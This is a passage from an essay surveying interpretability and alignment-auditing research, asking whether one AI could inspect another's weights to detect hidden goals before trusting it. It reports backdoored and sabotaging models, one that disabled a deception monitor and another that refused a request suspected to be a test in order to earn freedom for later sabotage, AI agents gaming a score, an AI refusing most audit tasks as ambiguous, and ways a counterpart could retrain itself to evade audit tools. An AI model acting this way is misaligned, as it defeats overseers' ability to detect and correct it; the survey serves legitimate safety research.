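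A network like this could serve as the small, readable negotiator that listeners on Yudkowsky's side proposed. Ok and Lee (2026) give this idea some support in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*. They asked three leading language models to build a system that answers school science questions, without training it. All three wrote a table with one fact per row, and a reader can trace most answers to a single sentence. In one of these systems, using only the best-matching fact for each option lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 49.1%.

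Written networks perform worse than trained ones. The best of Ok and Lee's written systems answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, while a small conventional language model with further training got 82.1%. Astra's written networks for recognising handwritten digits scored about 50%, against 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Models can write readable networks for tasks that require only a few rules or facts, but negotiating on behalf of an AI is unlikely to be such a task.

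### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Opus read weights using their general skills. In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt instead trained a language model specifically to read weights. The model was Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion weights, and its targets were tiny language-model-like networks with about 2,000.

A language model normally starts by converting each word into a long list of numbers. Instead of entering the target's weights as text, Kabra and colleagues added a layer that converts each row of the weights into a list of the same length, with a tag to show which matrix the row came from. The reader then received these lists together with a question in English.

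The reader was first trained to calculate what a target network would output. The basic operation is to multiply inputs by weights and add the results. For about 2,000 training steps the reader did no better than chance at this, and then its accuracy jumped to about 92%. When it had to perform several operations in a row, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which a reader can reach on that task while ignoring the weights. When ordinary code handled the sequence and the reader did only the multiplications, in five separate passes, it predicted the outputs of new networks with 99% accuracy. This shows that a language model can use weights in this form, but not that it understood the networks, since the code did all the chaining.

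Kabra and colleagues then trained a second reader to look for problems in networks. They generated about 4,400 networks, many with harmless defects such as dead units or added noise, and trained the reader to answer questions such as whether a network had dead neurons or one dominant pathway. None of the training networks had a backdoor. They tested the reader on 100 new networks, half with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score.

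The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random bad network a higher score than a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The reader reached 0.93 on backdoors triggered by a particular word at the start of the input, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. It scored at least 0.74 on each kind, whereas the best hand-built statistic scored 0.93 on the easiest kind and 0.45 on very faint backdoors. The reader's consistency matters to an inspector that doesn't know which kind to expect.

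The error rate is still too high to support trust between AIs that don't know each other. At the setting that caught 94% of the easiest backdoors, the reader also flagged 20% of the clean networks. If one counterpart in ten had such a backdoor, then out of 1,000 counterparts the reader would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 180, so about two out of three flags would be false. Kabra and colleagues also say that the reader detects statistical side effects of backdoors rather than the mechanism. Starting from the reader that had learned to calculate outputs made overall detection worse, at 0.73 instead of 0.81. Feeding in every weight also becomes impractical beyond a few million weights, and any AI that anyone would negotiate with has far more.

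### When queries do as well as weights

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested three kinds of access to the same kind of network: weights as text, weights plus code, and queries only. The networks predicted whether a patient with a certain type of brain haemorrhage would die within a month. All the patients were simulated, so the researchers could plant relationships in the data and check whether Astra found them. One was a threshold, with risk rising once a laboratory value passed 6, and another was an interaction, with risk rising only when two values were both high.

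Given the weights as text, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. Liu and Yang also rearranged the internal units of two smaller networks and flipped some signs, which changed every weight but not what the networks compute. Astra's readings hardly changed, so it was following the calculation rather than recognising a pattern of numbers. At 3,457 weights, Astra became unreliable. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and instead described how the network behaves near one average patient.

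One audit used a 209-weight network trained on records in which many deaths among women farmers over 65 were hidden. Astra was asked which patients' risk looked wrong, and the table shows how often it succeeded. In the queries-only runs, Astra still had code for choosing inputs and analysing the network's answers.

| Astra's access | Threshold found (3,457 weights) | Interaction found (3,457 weights) | Mistreated group found (209 weights) |
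|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as text | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Weights plus code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Queries only, with code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

At sizes up to 38,401 weights, Astra with code found the planted relationship in all 39 runs. When Liu and Yang directly compared access to the weights with access to queries alone, Astra was equally accurate with both. They conclude that computation mattered and that access to the weights added nothing measurable. Even the language model was partly unnecessary. A simple search program found the mistreated group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 and its designers knew what sort of group to look for.

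Scores also depended on whether the model was willing to attempt the tasks. Given a one-sentence instruction, Astra refused 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks on the grounds that they had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang told it to choose a defensible interpretation and continue, it refused none of 24. A poor result in this field may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability.

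Two AIs have a reason to exchange weights only if the weights reveal something that answers to questions don't. The clinical networks are a poor test of this because queries work especially well on them. They have at most 20 inputs, and their predictions mostly change smoothly, so a few thousand well-chosen patients cover nearly everything they do. Queries are much less likely to find a backdoor in a language model. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possible triggers, and the model may behave perfectly on all but one. Kabra and colleagues cite a proof that someone can even construct a backdoor that no efficient search will set off. A plan to betray a partner in one particular situation is more like a backdoor than like the mistreated farmers. Liu and Yang's result shows that an inspector should use queries where they work, but it doesn't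 show that weights are useless where queries fail.

### Scores on a common test

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) turns earlier demonstrations into a benchmark of 42 tasks, ten of which test whether a model can read a network's weights. The model may analyse the weights with code but may not run the network, and the software checks for disguised attempts to run it. In one task, the model has to identify the environment a network learned in. In another, it compares a language model's weights before and after fine-tuning and has to identify the concept the fine-tuning taught, which is close to working out how someone has altered another AI.

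On the reading tasks, scored from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74, and DeepSeek v4-flash, the weakest model, averaged 0.47. These are minimums, because runs that the software flagged count as zero until someone reviews them. Marasini and colleagues scramble the internal coordinates of each network without changing what it does, so a model can't succeed by remembering where something is in a public network.

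The models did much worse when they had to judge what a network could become. Some of the requested changes were possible because the network already had the skill and something was blocking it, while others required a skill the network had never learned. The three Claude models all scored about 0.5 at telling these cases apart, roughly chance, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. When a counterpart appears unable to cheat, an inspector must similarly determine whether the ability is missing or only suppressed.

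### The dispute over "native" reading

The MIT post's subtitle claims that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal, whose criticism Goworek and colleagues summarise, objected that "natively" covers very different things. By his count, only three of the eight experiments used raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model let Astra use Python. If he is right, Astra had code available even when it failed to find the sycophantic Gemma. Liu and Yang's experiment supports his objection, since Astra performed so differently with and without code that one label can't sensibly cover both.

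Goedecke objects that the models are not superhuman at this. His pictures of the first layer show that a person with a few lines of code can get much of what Astra gets from the game networks. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AIs have privileged insight into other networks, but an inspector that isn't superhuman can still be useful by doing what a human researcher does, faster and more often.

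Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, was more impressed. He finds Astra surprisingly capable at old-fashioned interpretability research and sees nothing spooky in the results. One detail of the MIT post fits his view. When Astra analysed some tiny language models, it multiplied certain weight matrices together to find the parts that copy earlier text. This is a published method, but the researchers had not mentioned it to Astra.

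If Nanda is right, these results favour Christiano's view that early AIs will study each other with the same tools as human researchers. Astra's readings should then improve as the tools do, but Astra will also miss whatever the tools miss. Nothing in these experiments suggests that one network can perceive another's goals without such tools.

None of the experiments asked a model to identify a goal that a capable AI was hiding. The game networks pursue goals, but the prompts pointed out the rewards. An inspector would care about the dispositions of the sycophantic Gemma and the lying and scamming adapters, but Astra either missed these dispositions in the weights or could not describe them. When readers succeeded on language models, they mostly found that something was unusual. An honest AI with an unusual history would look unusual too, so an inspector that could detect only this would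 have to turn away many good partners or accept some bad ones.

Before handing over its weights, a counterpart might also alter them to avoid detection. Kabra and colleagues tested a version of this by training backdoored networks to look normal on the statistics that hand-built detectors use. Their reader's AUROC was 0.82 on these networks, against 0.89 on the ordinary version of the same backdoor. This result is encouraging but limited, because the disguise was aimed at the other detectors. Nobody in these studies trained a network to fool the reader itself, as a treacherous counterpart would want to do.

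The case against reading goals from weights is also weak. In the text-only tests, models lacked tools that any inspector would have, and in the tests with code, the networks were mostly small or the models weren't allowed to run them. Within ten months, Anthropic's models went from guessing at game networks to identifying them almost every time. A fairer test would give a current model the weights of a full-sized language model with a hidden goal, and let it use code, run the language model and study its activations, as Astra did when it found the sycophantic Gemma.

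## How well audits with full access find hidden aims

Researchers have been running something close to this fairer test since 2025. They train a language model to have a hidden aim, then see whether auditors who don't know the aim can find it. The auditors can question the model, and many can also study its activations. They often find the aim, but not reliably enough for one AI to risk much on the result.

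### Why researchers find networks hard to read

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out three steps for reverse-engineering a network, all of which have problems: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions.

Single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units. Suppose a layer has only two units. "Contract" raises the first by 1, "weather" raises the second by 1, and "revenge" raises both by 0.7. Someone who sees 0.7 on both units can't tell whether the network is representing revenge, or contracts and weather together, each at 70% strength. Real layers have thousands of units, and there is no list of which combination represents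 which concept.

The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In the two-unit layer, a sparse autoencoder would probably represent the activation as "revenge", since that takes one entry instead of two. The shorter description is often reasonable, but it can be wrong, and the rewritten activations never match the originals exactly.

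Describing a model's parts also leaves out much of its computation. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces some components of a language model with more readable ones trained to imitate them, then traces the steps from a prompt to the model's output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the resulting graphs "(partially) reveal" those steps. The researchers got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a good explanation of how a model drafts a contract may not apply to how it would break one.

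The last step, checking, is hard because the right answer is rarely known. Anyone who misreads the chess engine's scoring function can reread the code, but nobody wrote down what a language model's features mean.

Neel Nanda, who found Astra's weight-reading impressive, had earlier argued that such problems will persist. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he used to believe, as many people hope, that a deceptive AI could fake its words but not its internal processes. He now thinks this view holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour. To rule out deception, an auditor has to show that no deceptive mechanism exists anywhere in the network. If a search finds nothing, Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He also asks whether it would be enough to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

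One reader replied that if you understood 99.9% of a model, you could run only that part. This would suit two AIs that are wary of each other, because the one being inspected could offer to run only what the inspector has explained. But another participant pointed out that each published explanation covers only a tiny part of a model, and none accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of that part.

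Nanda's pessimism is about superintelligence and human research along current lines. He takes high reliability to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He still expects interpretability to be useful as one of several imperfect checks. By December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind had given up on complete understanding in favour of methods it could test on today's models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

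### Audits of planted aims

Researchers can check whether an audit finds a hidden aim if they planted the aim themselves. In the best-known case, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

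The teams used several techniques, including running a sparse autoencoder and looking at which features became active. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, credit this technique with revealing the objective. The auditors also had methods that use only the model's outputs, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The game shows that people can find a concealed aim with a mixture of methods, but not what access to the internals contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a different game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability.

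Four teams are a small sample, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to audit, all from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions of each. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and a third is writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Half the models learned their behaviour from chats in which an assistant behaves that way, and half from documents describing a model that does. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

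The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion in bulk | The target continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
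| User sampling in bulk | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in bulk | The auditor writes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Saved conversations | The investigator reads another auditing program's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds an activation pattern associated with honesty | 22.3% |

"In bulk" means that another language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three tricks instead, it did no better than with chat alone. None of the three tricks requires access to the target's internals.

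Tools that use a model's internals helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from chats and had the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

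Internal tools sometimes helped the investigator find a hidden aim. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up, and with chat alone the investigator noticed this in 1 run out of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because it showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy. But prefilling in bulk raised it to 15.

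The investigator often failed to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it has several causes. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. With the model that cheats on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions. An AI that used this tool on an honest counterpart might refuse to trust it.

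A stronger investigator would probably waste less. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when it came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But the scoring is generous, since an inspector with ten suspicions, one correct, still doesn't know which to act on. The investigator also knew there was a planted behaviour to find. The success rates come only from models that had one, so they don't show how often the investigator would clear a model without one.

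Internals may still be useful despite the success of output-based tools. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a commercial model's words may be a worse guide to its aims, and its internals a better one by comparison. Two AIs deciding whether to exchange weights needn't choose between the approaches. An inspector with a copy of the counterpart can use every method in the table, and others that Nanda lists, such as questioning many copies that can't coordinate and looking for inconsistencies.

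### Asking questions about activations

Reading features takes skill and patience, so some researchers have trained a language model to do it and report in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version.

1. The researchers copy a language model and fine-tune the copy to answer questions about activations. Its million or so training examples ask, for instance, what instructions the original was following, whether a text was positive, or which words came just before or after. The finished copy is the oracle.
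2. They run the model under suspicion on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, about halfway through.
3. They write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder for each recorded activation. At the placeholder, the oracle has an activation $h$ of its own, and they add the recorded activation $v$ to it after scaling $v$ to the same length:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

   If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, they add (6, 8).

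4. The oracle answers in words.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on 20 models that each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt or the fine-tuning data. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Training also takes little compute, about ten hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

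An oracle reads activations, so it can report only what the model is computing on the chosen prompt. In the tests with secrets, the prompts asked for the secret outright. An inspector that didn't know which subject to raise might record activations in which the hidden aim plays no part. Each oracle was also a copy of the model from before anyone had planted a secret in it. An inspector would have to build its oracle from the model under suspicion or from a different model, and these experiments did not test using a different model.

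The oracle's answers are often unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it guesses even when it has little information, because nobody trained it to express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that it invents details or gives answers too vague to be wrong. It may also reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that, which reveals nothing an auditor couldn't have worked out by reading the prompt. Better training raised the oracle's overall score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, though they call the gain in capability marginal. They say that in many settings an auditor could learn as much by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

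Asking repeatedly can improve accuracy. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. An inspector could take such agreement seriously as evidence of a particular aim, but a lack of agreement would not show that there is no hidden aim, since the answers usually failed to agree even when there was a secret.

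### Clues in ordinary answers

An AI waiting for a chance to cheat might still answer differently from a loyal one, in ways too slight for a reader to notice. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested this with Olmo 3, a small open model. Amram instructed the model to secretly want to harm the user, but to act helpfully because it would have no opportunity to do harm. The model gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Filters removed any answer that mentioned harm or that a judge could tell from a normal one.

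Amram scored the remaining answers with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but that nobody has yet trained to be an assistant. The base model calculated how probable each answer $x_i$ was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and after a neutral description. The score for 30 answers is

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{30} \big[ \log P(x_i \mid \text{secretly harmful}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{neutral}) \big]$$

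Combining the answers turns weak evidence into strong evidence. If each of the 30 answers is 10% more probable under the harmful description, all 30 together are about 17 times more probable under it.

The score separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When Amram asked language models which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and Olmo itself 0.36, no better than guessing. The base model also distinguished a secret wish to harm from a secret wish to be the user's closest friend, with an AUROC of 0.88.

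This is a promising result for inspection, but the desire came from a written instruction, and a model that acquired a desire in training might not show the same signs. The method also requires the auditor to suspect the right aim and describe it at the start. It could not distinguish the two secretly motivated models when they wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice. The method needs only the counterpart's answers, so if it does work on trained aims, two AIs would have less reason to exchange weights.

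### Whether planted aims are easier to find

The main objection to all these audits is that researchers planted the aims, usually by fine-tuning the model on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces in the activations. A model that developed an aim by itself would do so over a long training run, while learning everything else. If planted aims are easier to find, the success rates overstate how well these audits would find aims that models developed by themselves.

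Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by training the same quirk into models in different ways. The three harmless quirks they used were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They built 61 small models and adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mainly from how the model had acquired it.

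In the most realistic version, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into data that the model's developers had used late in its ordinary training. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models only 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models. The researchers also trained fresh models of a different type on the outputs of the first set. The new models showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. This may be because the artificial training texts leave traces of their own, which a model trained only on another model's outputs does not inherit.

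The other results were less consistent. The training method that made a quirk easiest to read differed from one quirk to another, and sometimes changed with the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which many researchers had assumed makes a quirk harder to find, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the results, so the large differences are probably not due to chance. But the models had only about a billion weights, and the quirks were traits like a fondness for submarines, so the findings may not hold for larger models or for aims as serious as a plan to betray someone.

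An artificial model can also be unrealistic in ways that make it harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that some published test models had lost general ability, and one of them answered ordinary questions by repeating itself. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into words. The lens tended to reveal more about a model's quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 means the two orderings match exactly).

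Wang, Bau and Wallace then built medical models with a planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race. Models that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the racial bias, while models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less about the sex bias. These are only correlations, but they count against assuming that a more realistic model is always harder to read.

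The success rates therefore don't carry over to natural aims, as the objection says, though nobody can say how far off they are. Auditors usually did worst with the most realistic training method, which is a reason to expect natural aims to be harder to find. Measuring the difference directly would require a model whose natural aim someone already knew for certain, but natural aims have no answer key. A capable model might also deliberately mislead its auditors, which would make the true success rate even lower.

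Szablewski and colleagues' tools generally did best when they could compare a model's activations with those of the same model before it had the quirk. Leading commercial models often have no natural baseline for this comparison, and an AI that handed over a single set of weights would not provide one either. An AI that wanted the inspection to succeed could improve the odds by also disclosing earlier checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training.

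## Advantages a machine inspector might have over human researchers

Today's audits are limited partly by the people who do them. Expert auditors are scarce and get tired, and they can't make sense of a network's numbers until a tool has turned them into pictures or words. An AI inspector could escape those limits but would still face difficulties that come from the problem itself.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons, or units, in the older language model GPT-2, far more than a team of people would have explained by hand. GPT-4 looked at which words a neuron responded to and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's responses to text, and the explanation's score measured how well these guesses matched the real responses. Only about one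 neuron in 300 got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and OpenAI reported that the method worked poorly on larger models.

A high score also didn't show what a neuron was for. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the network capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the explanation "responds to full stops" would score well in both cases.

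### Many copies at once

A machine inspector can be copied, which removes the shortage of auditors. Copying also makes it possible to repeat an audit, since each new copy starts without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI auditors from 2025. One of them attempted a task that Marks and colleagues had given to four human teams, which was to find a model's hidden objective.

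| Auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator | Find the hidden objective | 13% of attempts |
| Many investigators with pooled findings | The same | 42% of attempts |
| Test builder | Build a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% of attempts |
| Conversation prober | Hold hundreds of conversations and report worrying behaviour | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

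A single investigator tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many partly corrected this. Running more copies helps more with finding the answer than with recognising it. If ten investigators each had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but something would still have to pick out the right report. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same game it used to test it, so its success rates may be lower on other models.

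Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to train faults out of smaller models. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals were versions of one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did better in follow-up conversations about power seeking but worse in those about sycophancy. A copy costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, but a large group of copies is less useful than an equally large group of people who think differently.

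### Patience for repetitive checks

Interpretability tools produce more output than people can read. A sparse autoencoder can find millions of features in one model, and a person spending a minute on each would need about eight years of full-time work to review one million. Goworek and colleagues argue that AI agents could take over this sort of inspection even without superhuman skill.

An inspector that makes a million checks has to carry out each one as described. *The Story is Not the Science*, a 2026 study of interpretability research by AI agents, found that the agents' work often didn't match their descriptions of it. In one case, an agent reported how closely part of a network reproduced the whole network's outputs, but it used only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set. The error was small and another AI agent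 caught it, so machines can do some of the checking too.

### Reading numbers without translating them

A person has to study activations through a chart, a list of example texts or a named feature, and each of these leaves something out. A network can take the activations themselves as input. This helped when Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why another model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given activations from the last 50 words or word pieces, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, which was better than a language model that got the same question and the full text. With only the final activation, it scored 1.26. So the activations held something useful that the text didn't make plain, though 2.10 is a low score.

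Another problem is that different sets of weights can describe the same network. An adapter usually stores each change to a model as two small matrices that are multiplied together, and many pairs give the same product, much as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both give 12. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every equivalent pair to one standard form before passing it to a trained reader. The reader can then predict an adapter's attributes and performance without running the model.

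The inspected model's size is a harder obstacle. The iter.ca notes *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* use Llama 3.1 8B as an example. It has 8 billion weights and can take in 131,072 words or word pieces at once. Even with 4,096 weights packed into the space of each word or word piece, a reader of the same design could take in only 6.7% of the model.

### Readers trained on thousands of networks

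A machine reader can practise on tens of thousands of networks whose purpose is known, which is more than any human researcher could study. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) made 60,000 image classifiers, each by retraining the last 400,000 weights of an existing network to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. A reader trained on the weights of these classifiers correctly named the object for 71.3% of new classifiers, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

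The reader did poorly on networks that differed slightly from those it was trained on. When Atkinson gave it classifiers that had learned two kinds of object, its top two answers included at least one of the two 28.8% of the time, and both only 1.4% of the time. A reader trained on AIs with one simple aim might do just as badly on an AI with two.

Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles on several kinds of task, and in ten of twelve comparisons, the oracle trained on all of them did best. Its training included no activations from fine-tuned models, yet when they gave it the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, it detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, even though the prompt was harmless.

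### Any number of invented situations

An inspector with a copy of the counterpart can invent situations and see what the copy does in them. Human auditors do this too, but they can't write and read as many. In an experiment at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) had an AI auditor test five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it. The auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. In one, it asked a model to repair a crashed safety monitor, and the model made the parts that look for deception return nothing.

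The AI auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human who also read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours. The AI had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of them hid the evidence, because even the harmless models in this test misbehaved in various ways. An AI inspector could avoid this mistake by reading the highest-scoring conversations itself.

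A model that recognises a test is a more serious problem. One saboteur, asked to release another AI without permission, wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test. If so, it wrote, refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom for sabotage later, and it then refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but Treutlein and colleagues did not test models trained to hide their intentions or to notice evaluations.

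### What the extra effort leaves unsolved

These advantages let an inspector try more things, but it still needs a way to tell when it has found the counterpart's goals. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that agents' findings can vary substantially between runs and often can't be checked against a known right answer. Agreement with human experts isn't enough to validate the findings, because it can hide deeper problems in how the agents are judged. Training a better reader doesn't solve this either. Atkinson could mark his reader's answers because he had decided what each classifier would learn, but nobody has a collection of capable AIs whose natural goals are known.

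*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research on poorly defined questions could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. If many copies of an inspector made the same mistake, their agreement would make the inspector more confident in a wrong conclusion.

AI researchers do much better when someone gives them a score to improve, as Chen and colleagues did for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The AIs proposed a training method, applied it to a small model, saw the result and tried again, for up to 48 hours. If a model scored $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the method had closed this share of the gap:

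$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so failing to improve on even a single benchmark gave a method an overall score of zero.

The AIs reduced all ten faults. The researchers collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety, and the AIs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The AIs took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the AIs' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the AIs' results. Anthropic says Claude's best method did 20% better than that proposal.

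Anthropic does not treat this experiment as a direct comparison between AIs and people. The people had up to eight hours to design a method but never saw how it scored, so they couldn't revise it. Each AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Of the 1,601 AI attempts, 39 involved cheating, and in most of these the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The experiment is good evidence that AIs can search through training methods quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people.

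The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives little evidence about whether AIs can infer another model's intentions. The AIs were told which fault to fix and which benchmarks measured it, and they didn't need to know why the model had the fault. If a model deceives less after training, it may have lost a motive for deceiving, it may only ever have had a bad habit, or it may have kept the motive and learned not to act on it in situations like those tested. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the AIs had never seen and to longer test conversations, which makes it less likely that the fix was narrow, but all three explanations remain possible, and an inspector has to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI researcher has nothing to improve when no benchmark exists for a fault, and there would be no benchmark for another AI's plan to betray one particular partner.

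The inspector may also lack the concepts it needs. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that some neurons might represent things that humans have no words for. An inspector trained to answer in human language would probably give the nearest familiar description, much as Astra called an unfamiliar game Frogger. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, suspect that a lack of good basic units for describing what networks compute holds back automated interpretability. Extra copies of an inspector would all start with the same inadequate units. An AI might invent better units, but Gao and colleagues also say that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

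Finally, the counterpart may be as capable as the inspector. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, it found training data that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. So an AI can improve a model at least as capable as itself, but nobody had trained that checkpoint to resist.

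The inspector has one lasting advantage over an equally capable counterpart. Its copy of the counterpart is frozen, so the inspector can question it repeatedly from the same starting point, and the copy can't learn from one session to the next. A treacherous counterpart therefore has to disguise its goals before handing over the weights. It could do this by running the usual auditing tools on itself and retraining until they found nothing, using the same cycle of training and testing that Chen and colleagues used to remove faults.

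### A counterpart that wants to be understood

Human researchers have had to study models that did nothing to make themselves easier to read. An AI that would gain from being trusted has a reason to help its inspector, and it could do so in ways the inspector can check.

The AI being inspected could supply its training records. In Anthropic's auditing game, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were both important in finding the hidden objective. Records would help more with aims that came from particular examples than with aims that came from training as a whole. The inspector would also have to check that the records were complete and belonged to the network it was inspecting.

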